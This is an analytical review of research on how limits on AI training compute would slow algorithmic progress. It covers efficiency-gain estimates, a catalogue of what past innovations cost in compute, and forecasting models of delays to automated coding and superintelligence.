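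The total gain is very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the curve through a measured point, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. In both cases, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap, and few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs well. The finding that most of the progress depends on scale is therefore much more secure than the figure of 3,360.

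Some later evidence would raise the estimated scale-dependent share above 88%. The reconstruction assumes that mixture-of-experts models give a constant 2x gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, of 7x at 10^22 FLOP and 20x at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain kept growing with compute. They disagree about how fast it grows, but either result alone would raise the share.

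Epoch AI notes, however, that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. Scale dependence cannot easily explain this improvement, but better data could.

### Tests on slightly larger models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, asked whether language models would keep improving if compute were frozen. They sorted innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or do harm until models are large. From published results, they estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, both of which they class as compute-dependent. The compute-independent innovations they reviewed had gains below 2.

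They then trained two versions of nanoGPT, a simple open-source language model, for 50,000 steps each. Several of the methods they tested change attention, the operation that relates each word in a passage to the others. Multi-query attention saves memory, sparse attention skips some of the comparisons, and FlashAttention does the same arithmetic while moving less data on the chip. A gain below 1 means the method wasted compute.

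| Method | Gain with about 50 million parameters | Gain with about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| These three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but not prevent it. Compute-independent methods would still improve models of a fixed size, but developers would miss the larger gains that need scale.

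The results fit this conclusion only loosely. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, little would be left at the size of a commercial model. The compute-dependent methods improved with size, as predicted, but according to the reported figures, neither saved any training compute even in the larger model. Those figures may be too low, because the larger model ended with lower error with either method than without it, and by the study's definition that should give a gain of at least 1. The runs were short, at 50,000 steps compared with about 600,000 for a fully trained nanoGPT.

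Whether FlashAttention helps a developer under a cap depends on what the cap limits. It barely changed the number of operations but cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320. A developer with a fixed stock of chips could therefore use it to train more, but it would not help with a limit on operations.

### Gains from better data

A cap on compute leaves developers free to improve their data, and at small scale better data may matter more than better model design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of seven model designs and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Each run used up to 10^19 FLOP, and the models were scored on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, newer model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain and newer data a 12-fold gain. The newest design and data together gave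 about a 15-fold gain, well below the 44-fold gain expected if the two effects multiplied.

Most of the newer datasets were better selections from the same scrape of the internet, so this kind of progress relies on a limited supply of text. The gains may also shrink as models grow, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can learn from almost anything useful. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at low compute but did harm when compute was plentiful. A cap low enough to keep models small would therefore leave developers in the range where careful data selection helps most.

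In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he has never trained a language model, examines how much cheaper it has become to match OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a small open model called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the chips and 8 from better data. Cunningham and colleagues give a higher figure for a similar target, attributing to algorithms a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the training time needed to reach GPT-2's prediction error. Even if many individual inventions contribute little at small scale, developers have cut the cost of reaching a modest fixed capability at least a hundredfold in seven years,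 not counting cheaper hardware.

### What a compute cap would hold back

If part of the measured rise in efficiency comes from using older algorithms at larger scale, a freeze on training compute stops that part immediately.

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if modern Transformers were trained with more compute each year, their efficiency relative to an LSTM would appear to grow about 63% a year without any new method. Suppose measured efficiency triples each year and this effect accounts for a factor of 1.63. If compute were frozen, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3/1.63, or about 1.84, each year. After two years, effective compute would be 3.4 times its starting level, compared with nine times if all the efficiency gains had continued. The example is rough because it combines two estimates made in different ways, but it shows how much scale dependence could strengthen a cap on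 compute.

Forethought reaches a similar result from the first version of the study. Efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 when measured at the growing compute budgets that developers used, but 155-fold when measured at a constant 10^18 FLOP. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounted for almost all of the 155-fold gain. Forethought infers that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates implied, and that this weakens the case for also banning research on algorithms.

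Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers would keep using methods already found, such as Transformers, and would get the full gain those methods offer at the permitted size. The level of the cap therefore matters a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period. A cap near the size of today's largest runs would preserve all the gains accumulated up to that scale and would only prevent further growth.

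Past gains are also a limited guide to progress under a freeze at today's scale. Large budgets may have opened up methods that researchers had no reason to look for when models were small, and nobody knows how many remain to be found. Forethought accepts that progress under a freeze could therefore be faster than the historical record at small scale implies. Epoch AI thinks large gains at fixed compute are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already, but does not rule them out.

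### Reinforcement learning

All these experiments concern pretraining. Much of the recent improvement in AI has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on experiments with it, mostly on mathematics problems. They described the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

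R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Many popular techniques mainly changed the speed of learning and left the ceiling almost unchanged, but a few raised it. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The compute-equivalent gain is not finite for scores between those two values, because the old method would never reach them on the fitted curve. A cap would not remove this kind of improvement if a run of the permitted size could come close to the ceiling.

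Other results suggest that a cap would be more effective. Khatri and colleagues found that methods that perform better with little compute can perform worse with more. Reinforcement learning also works better on larger models. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover these experiments, reports that a much larger mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with one-sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. A limit on pretraining would therefore also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably depends strongly on scale, partly because a weak model produces too few successes to learn from, but finds no conclusive evidence.

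It is also unclear how close developers are to the ceilings. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that the curve usually flattens only far beyond the compute that most researchers can afford. Before that point, the score rises by a roughly constant amount each time compute doubles, and a cap would prevent those increases. In mathematics, the fitted curves reliably predicted results up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but they were less consistent in coding and planning.

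Developers under a cap on total training compute could also shift some compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A developer with the same split could increase its reinforcement learning compute tenfold by giving up about a third of its pretraining compute.

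## The research record: what past innovations cost and how fast efficiency rises

Published papers give some evidence of how much compute it takes to discover a training method, because most describe the experiments behind the method they introduce.

### What 36 innovations cost

Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) collected this evidence in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, or in the earlier models they were based on. The innovations include new network designs, ways of filtering text, and ways of splitting a training run across many chips.

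For each innovation, Barnett estimated the operations (FLOP) used to train every model in the original paper and added them up. He also calculated the speed of the hardware in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). Training the models in the paper that introduced the Transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight chips. Some researchers supplied figures missing from their papers, but other gaps remained.

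Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Nearly all are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so researchers could test them in a few steps without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. One method for splitting up training briefly used the equivalent of about 480 Nvidia H100 chips.

Among the other 27, the number of operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year. Hardware use across the catalogue grew about 2.1-fold a year. Computing power per dollar grew about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the rise.

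Barnett found that either limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 or limiting hardware to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

### How well the catalogue supports that conclusion

The catalogue covers a decade, and the result depends heavily on the date of the innovation. Barnett's figures give these counts for a cap of 2 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2's training compute:

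| Date of innovation | Innovations in the catalogue | Possible under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2021 | 15 | 13 |
| 2022 and 2023 | 13 | 8 |
| 2024 | 8 | 0 |

Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used more than 30 times the cap. They may not have needed that much, since DeepSeek developed five of the eight, and a company with a large cluster has little reason to keep its tests small. Still, the finding that half the innovations could have been developed under the cap describes the past decade better than it describes current research.

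The hardware result is missing more data. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for none of those from 2024. A limit of eight H100s also restricts researchers less than it seems to, because they can run the chips for longer. At 40% of their top speed, eight H100s would perform about 10^23 operations in a year, roughly the number the Chinchilla study used to correct the balance between model size and data.

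Counting innovations also treats them as equally valuable. The Transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gain in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, would have been well under the GPT-2 cap. The Chinchilla study used about 50 times the permitted amount, but its correction matters mainly for large training runs, which the cap would have forbidden anyway.

Barnett acknowledges that his method leaves out several of the resources that innovation requires. Papers rarely report failed experiments, which may use far more compute than successful ones. Final training runs use a small share of research compute, but that share doesn't show how much failed experiments use because, as Epoch AI explains, the rest also goes to other work, such as generating training data.

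Even if such errors are large, a very strict cap would still have allowed a substantial share of past innovations. Using the reported operation counts, the GPT-2 cap would have allowed 21 of the 36 innovations in the catalogue. If every innovation had needed ten times as many operations, the cap would have allowed 15. At a hundred times, it would have allowed 12, mainly because nine needed almost no operations. If researchers could have managed with a tenth of the reported amount, it would have allowed 25.

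Testing at scale is harder to account for. A paper may introduce a method using small models, with the expensive tests on large ones coming later. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good at small scale but fail at large scale. A cap on experiments would make it harder to find out which methods fail. That would matter less to developers who could train only small models, since they could test their methods at the permitted size.

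The catalogue also leaves out the earlier research each paper built on, the unpublished methods of closed companies, and all of post-training. Post-training experiments may have needed less compute than pretraining experiments in the past, but spending on reinforcement learning has been rising. Epoch AI thinks some post-training methods, including training models to reason at length, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2. Researchers under a strict cap might therefore have thought of such a method without learning that it was valuable.

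However, the researchers in Barnett's catalogue had little reason to save compute. Under a cap they would probably run smaller tests, stop unpromising ones sooner, and look for methods suited to small models. The catalogue therefore gives a minimum for the compute that past research used, but the same research might have been possible with less.

Barnett projects that, if the trends continue, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s by 2028. It will also use about 10^24 FLOP, excluding innovations with negligible operations. He thinks caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress, even though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train the largest models in 2025. But in his data, researchers with more hardware also used more operations, so part of the trend may reflect growing budgets rather than growing needs. Either way, a cap just above today's largest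 training runs would not affect most of this research.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

How long a cap on training runs remains useful depends on how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* found a 44-fold reduction for one fixed level of image recognition performance between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Later estimates for language models are all higher but vary widely.

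Ho and colleagues based their estimate of about threefold a year on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. They started from a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters and amount of training data. They assumed that better methods have the same effect as multiplying each quantity by a constant factor every year, and estimated the factors from the models' results. Tadepalli gives an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the halving time, equivalent to a gain of 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year.

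The uncertainty is probably wider, because the formula assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the estimate will be too low if developers with better methods also train larger models, and too high if they train smaller ones. Anson Ho, the original study's lead author, has since called this objection potentially devastating and accepts that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

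*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, also led by Ho, combines results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale for 179 models. It separates compute from methods with this equation:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. The researchers estimated k from three families of Llama models. Models in the same family share methods and data but differ in training compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

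This estimate depends heavily on 12 Llama models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 family gives a 20-fold gain. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

In the same study, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 points a year on the study's scale. With training compute held fixed, better methods alone would have added about 0.3 points a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. As a rough estimate from the central figures, freezing training compute would leave a little over half the pace of progress, provided that methods kept improving as fast as before.

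Aaron Scher reached much higher figures in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks and, for each score, found every model that reached it with less training compute than any model before. He then fitted a line to each score's models to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The median line gives a 16-fold fall each year, and an average weighted by his judgement of each line's reliability gives about 60-fold.

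As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to an efficiency gain of at least 40-fold a year.

The individual lines vary widely, from a yearly gain of about twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. Removing two models that a critic considered unusually inefficient lowered the weighted average to 44 but left the median at 16, so the median seems the safer figure. The critic also objected that developers increasingly tune models to the benchmarks, and that recent reasoning models use more compute when they run, which training compute doesn't include. Even so, the critic predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year at one capability level, not far from Scher's prediction of 20-fold.

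| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | Not given |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | about 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable language models | about 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training | about 10 | 2 to 50 |
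| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16 or 60 | 2 to 200 around Scher's best guess of 20 |

The estimates cover different periods and stages of training. Ho and colleagues measured only pretraining, while Scher's figures also capture some of the benefit of post-training. That benefit can be large, judging by early reasoning models, for which Epoch AI cites roughly tenfold gains on science and mathematics tests.

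The share of improvement credited to better methods also depends on the target chosen. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that older methods can reach an easy target with modestly more compute, so better methods appear to contribute little. If the target is hard, the older methods might need an enormous amount of compute, and better methods then appear to explain almost all the improvement.

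Byrnes doubts that the core learning algorithms have improved nearly this fast. Leaving aside the Transformer and the correct choice of settings, he guesses that their efficiency has risen less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Engineers also find ways to make better use of particular chips, but those gains are limited because no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time. He thinks much of the remaining improvement comes from better data, including data produced by other AI models.

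### Catching up and advancing the frontier

The widest gap in the table exists mostly because Scher measured something different. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the contribution of better methods to capabilities that no model has yet reached.

Catching up is easier because developers know the capability is possible and may know how the first company achieved it. They can also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of its training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation appears as a large gain in efficiency. But distillation alone would not have produced a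 model more capable than the original.

Scher counts distilled models because future developers will be able to use distillation too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes the distilled models its researchers could identify, to isolate the relationship between capability and a model's own training compute. Including distilled models is better for estimating how soon other developers can match today's best models, while excluding them is better for estimating how far the best models could advance on a fixed budget.

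*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives both rates from a single dataset of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The researchers estimated how much of the variation in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from training compute, from improvements shared across the field, and from the particular developer.

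The shared improvements cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first part of the period and the last, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Training compute for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and Mertens and colleagues found that this increase alone could account for all the improvement at the frontier.

Further down the scale, better methods mattered much more. The compute needed to reach one modest score, first reached by January 2023, fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers were included. If those reductions took about two years, efficiency rose roughly 7-fold and 90-fold per year, respectively. The second figure is especially sensitive to unusual models because it rests on the single most efficient model that reached the score.

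Mertens and colleagues infer that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute grows more slowly. But their data end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. Epoch AI has noted that capabilities later improved without much growth in training compute, so methods and data may now contribute more at the frontier than they did in the period studied.

The distinction matters most when some developers can ignore a cap. If everyone obeys, catch-up progress can still let smaller training runs reach existing capabilities, but nobody can distil from a stronger model until someone has built it. If an exempt company or country keeps building stronger models, developers under the cap may be able to train on those models' outputs. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* estimates that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

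### How a fixed cap erodes

Suppose a capability needs G times the permitted training compute with today's methods, and better methods reduce that requirement by a factor of r each year. The capability comes within the cap after

years = log(G) / log(r)

The table gives the results for three starting gaps:

| Yearly gain | Capability needs 10 times the cap | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
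| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The rows for rates of 16 and 60 apply to capabilities that some model already has. For capabilities that no model has yet, the rates of 3 and 6 are a better starting point, though they are still very uncertain.

The cap would delay a new capability by less than the time shown, because developers would need some time to reach it even without a cap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year. If that growth continued without a cap, a capability needing 1,000 times the compute of today's largest training run would arrive after about 2.6 years if efficiency rose threefold a year, or 2.0 years if it rose sixfold. A cap at the size of today's largest run would delay it by about 3.7 years at the threefold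 rate, or 1.8 years at the sixfold rate.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that if methods kept improving indefinitely, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. He therefore thinks governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

If efficiency rises threefold a year, a regulator trying to keep an existing capability out of reach would have to lower a cap of 10^25 FLOP to about 4 × 10^23 after three years. At 16-fold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 2 × 10^21, close to GPT-2's training compute. If a cap that low also covered experiments, it would rule out the original development of every 2024 innovation in Barnett's catalogue.

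These calculations all assume that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate under the cap, but the historical rates come from years when both training runs and experiments were growing rapidly. The yearly gain of about 1.84-fold in the earlier example leaves out the benefit of using older methods at larger scale. At that rate, closing a thousandfold gap would take about 11 years instead of 6.3. Limits on experiments could slow the search for new methods further.

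Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. In that case, capabilities would eventually stop improving if training compute stopped growing, even if algorithms kept getting better. But a lasting cap would give researchers more reason to look for methods that suit small training runs.

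## Forecasting models: how long a stop in compute growth would delay AI

The estimates of how quickly a fixed cap erodes assumed that algorithms would keep improving at their old rate. Algorithmic progress instead depends on compute in two forecasting models. In the simpler one, by Whitfill and colleagues, it depends only on the compute used for experiments. In the AI Futures Model, it also depends on human researchers and AI systems that do research.

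Both use METR's time horizons to measure progress. A time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. METR measures it on software tasks.

### From compute growth to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute. They combine this with the law introduced earlier, by which steady growth in experiment compute makes algorithmic efficiency grow at λ/β times the same rate. If training compute and experiment compute grow in proportion, the result is

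growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Research compute is the sum of training compute and experiment compute. ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. In the bracket, the 1 represents the effect of larger training runs, and λ/β represents the effect of the better algorithms that larger experiments make possible.

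If ε stays constant as models improve, the formula implies that halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a doubling that took seven months would take fourteen. Whitfill and colleagues infer a constant ε from two steady trends. The time horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and OpenAI's research compute grew at a roughly constant rate from 2018 to 2025. They reconstructed OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, with some guesswork about chips and prices.

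Including research staff changes this result only modestly. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human labour to their model, using estimates for OpenAI, where staff numbers grew 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth while hiring continues reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. By the same formula, stopping compute growth would eventually reduce horizon growth by about 90%.

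Neither version of the model includes AI systems that do research, so neither allows for a software-only intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues say the model would hold only until one began.

### A test on two model families

If ε is constant, then among models trained with the same methods, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from other benchmarks.

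A single slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well, explaining 91% of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks. The gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95% and gave an ε of about 0.45, meaning that ten times as much training compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, explaining 97%.

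With this slope, METR's trend implies that algorithmic efficiency grew about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. The 3.5-fold estimate is close to Ho and colleagues', but unlike theirs, it includes post-training improvements.

Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two families. It also covers only the link between training compute and time horizon. The forecast of how a hardware freeze would affect research depends on the law connecting experiment compute to better algorithms, which remains an assumption.

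### The projected delays

To produce dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its computing costs up to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that the 2029–2030 growth rate would continue afterwards. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that.

AI that completes one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the one-month milestone comes seven years later than on the old trend. More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. For example, if the growth rate halves today, a milestone two years away takes four years and one five years away takes ten. Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. With the curved fit, the milestone for one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead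 of two.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* explains why compute growth might slow even without government restrictions. Investors would probably rather expand in tenfold steps and check the returns each time than pay for a thousandfold increase at once, and each new project takes longer to complete than the last. If compute growth slows anyway, a legal freeze would delay AI by less than a comparison with the past trend implies.

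More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter than seven months. METR's estimate for the period since 2023, which Tadepalli uses, is about 131 days. For the same past growth in compute, a shorter doubling time means more progress per unit of compute growth, so the forecast date for every milestone is earlier. It also weakens the argument for the rule, because if time horizons began growing faster without a matching acceleration in compute, the two did not grow in proportion.

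### A freeze in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, built its model to predict when AI will automate AI research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines an automated coder as an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. The takeoff is the period from that milestone to superintelligence, which means AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

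The model extrapolates METR's time horizons and includes a guess at the time horizon an automated coder would need. Its developers think each doubling of the horizon will eventually become easier than the last, because an AI that outperforms humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. In the model, AI also speeds up research in two ways. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, and better "research taste" helps it choose experiments and learn from them. Extra coding helps less and less as the company runs short of compute for experiments.

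In 2026 one of the developers used the model to estimate what would happen if training and experiment compute stopped growing. The estimate was informal, posted as a reply in a forum discussion about a proposed moratorium on new data centres. It used an unreleased version of the model with the parameter values of Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the project.

| Start of the freeze | Automated coder arrives | Time from automated coder to superintelligence |
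|---|---|---|
| No freeze | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |

With the earlier freeze, the automated coder arrives about twelve years after the start of 2027 instead of three, so progress is four times slower. The later freeze lengthens the remaining wait from 1.2 years to 2.2.

The developer then reconstructed the fourfold slowdown by hand. Experiment compute is growing about threefold a year, and the project expects this to slow to about twofold by 2030. Based on interviews and surveys, the project estimates that multiplying experiment compute by 10 multiplies research effort by about 2.5. At these growth rates, the added experiment compute therefore raises research effort by roughly 30–55% a year.

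Human labour adds less. It is growing about twofold a year, which the project expects to slow to 1.5-fold. The project estimates that 100 times as much coding labour would only double research effort, and the developer raised this to threefold to allow for growth in the number of researchers. Labour then raises research effort by about 10–20% a year. With 40% for compute and 15% for labour, compute's share of the growth is

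log(1.4) / [log(1.4) + log(1.15)] ≈ 0.7

So about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from experiment compute, and a freeze would leave the other 30%.

Algorithmic progress would take years to fall to 30% of its normal rate, because a company would keep the chips it had when the freeze began and its shortfall would grow only as it missed later purchases. The developer estimated that algorithms would improve at about half their normal rate on average over the first twelve years. Stopping the growth of training compute would also remove roughly half of overall progress, leaving about a quarter of the normal pace.

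The average of one half is the weakest step. The developer took it from a curve that Anthropic's Claude generated, and noted that the curve might be wrong. The reconstruction also uses the model's own parameters, so its agreement with the computer run helps explain the result but does not independently confirm it.

The hand calculation also omits AI's contribution to research. Growing AI labour would partly make up for the missing chips. But in the model, extra coding labour alone can raise research effort at most 15-fold, because the shortage of experiments then prevents further gains. Economic theory gives a similar ceiling for complements. The developer thought the two omissions might roughly cancel out.

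### Why the starting date matters

A freeze stops compute from growing but leaves existing chips in use. If experiment compute grows two- to threefold a year, a freeze at the start of 2029 would leave four to nine times as much of it in use as a freeze at the start of 2027. By 2029 the automated coder is also little more than a year away in the model, so a freeze would prevent little growth before it arrives.

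The delay therefore depends on how close the automated coder is when the freeze begins. Three months after publishing the model, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. If mid-2028 is right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would begin about a year and a half before the milestone, much like the 2029 freeze in the original run. The delay would then probably be closer to one year than to nine, and a freeze in 2029 would be too late to delay the automated coder. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August 2026, reports that the team's medians ranged from 2027 to 2030.

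The same post gives results from a later version of the model for rules that limit the share of compute a company may spend on improving its models. Starting such a rule earlier delays the automated coder more but lengthens the takeoff less than starting it later. This is probably because the total stock of chips keeps growing under such a rule, so companies have more hardware by the time a delayed automated coder arrives. In the freeze runs, by contrast, the earlier start lengthened both periods.

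The AI Futures Project would prefer to gain time late in the takeoff, when it thinks the risks are greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. In its modelling, a limit on AI labour fits that aim better than a limit on shares of compute. If companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research, progress would be faster at low capability levels than under the compute rule, but slower at high ones.

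### Taking away compute already in use

*How slower does takeoff go with 10x less compute* uses a modified AI Futures Model to compare two companies whose compute and labour stop growing at the same milestone, one of which also loses 90% of its existing research compute at that point. The cut makes takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown would be larger relative to a company whose compute and labour kept growing normally.

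The original model multiplies all the training compute used so far by the efficiency of today's algorithms, as if a new algorithm also improved training runs that finished years ago. A sudden cut in compute barely changes that total, so capability in the model keeps rising at nearly the rate of algorithmic progress. In the modified version, a better algorithm raises only the value of compute used after its discovery. Progress falls to a tenth of its former speed immediately after the cut, then partly recovers as better algorithms get more out of the remaining chips.

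The slowdown eventually settles at

N = (m × 10^β)^(1/(1+β))

where N is the slowdown, m is the factor by which the cut reduces research effort, and β again measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If m is 2.5, as in the hand calculation, N is 5 when β is 1 and about 6.3 when β is 2. The slowdown is larger than the loss of research effort because a company with fewer chips needs better algorithms to reach the same capability, and each further improvement is harder to find.

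A cut in compute takes effect at once, so its slowdown factor depends much less on the starting date than it does for a freeze. Making the cut two years before the automated coder lowers the median slowdown factor only from about 6 to about 5. The delay in years still shrinks as the milestone approaches, because less work remains to be slowed. A reader who had separately modelled military strikes on AI hardware commented that removing 90% of the leading laboratory's compute and attacking the supply chain would delay superintelligence by about 7.5 years. In the reader's model, the delay fell to six months if the strike came just before training finished.

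### Where the two models disagree

| | Whitfill and colleagues | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| What improves algorithms | Experiment compute, with human staff added in an appendix | Experiment compute, human staff, AI coding and AI research taste |
| Effect of compute on time horizon | The same multiplication for every tenfold increase | Later doublings become easier |
| Software-only intelligence explosion | Excluded | Possible |

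Without AI labour, the two models give similar long-run results for a complete stop in compute growth. In the human-staff version of the model by Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress slows to about 10% of its normal pace. In the hand calculation for the AI Futures Model, it slows to about 15%, because algorithms provide about half of progress and eventually improve at 30% of their normal rate.

The models differ more over the first decade. Whitfill and colleagues leave out the adjustment period because it lasts only months when compute is growing fast. That is reasonable for a slowdown, but after a complete stop the adjustment takes years, and their proportional rule would wrongly imply that progress ends at once. Their underlying law gives a better estimate. With λ and β both set to 1 and efficiency initially growing 3.5-fold a year, twelve years of frozen compute would multiply the time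 horizon by about 3.5, roughly as much as one year did at the 2019–2025 rate. In the AI Futures run, the same twelve years bring about three normal years of progress.

Much of the remaining gap depends on how time horizons will grow, and there is little evidence on that. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Thomas Kwa, first author of METR's original time-horizon study, objects that the AI Futures Model is highly sensitive to how much faster than exponential that growth is. METR's tasks are also self-contained, whereas most months-long human work requires collaboration, so it is unclear what a very long time horizon would mean in practice. When one user of the model's December 2025 version set time horizons to grow exponentially with effective compute, the automated coder was not forecast to arrive until 2042.

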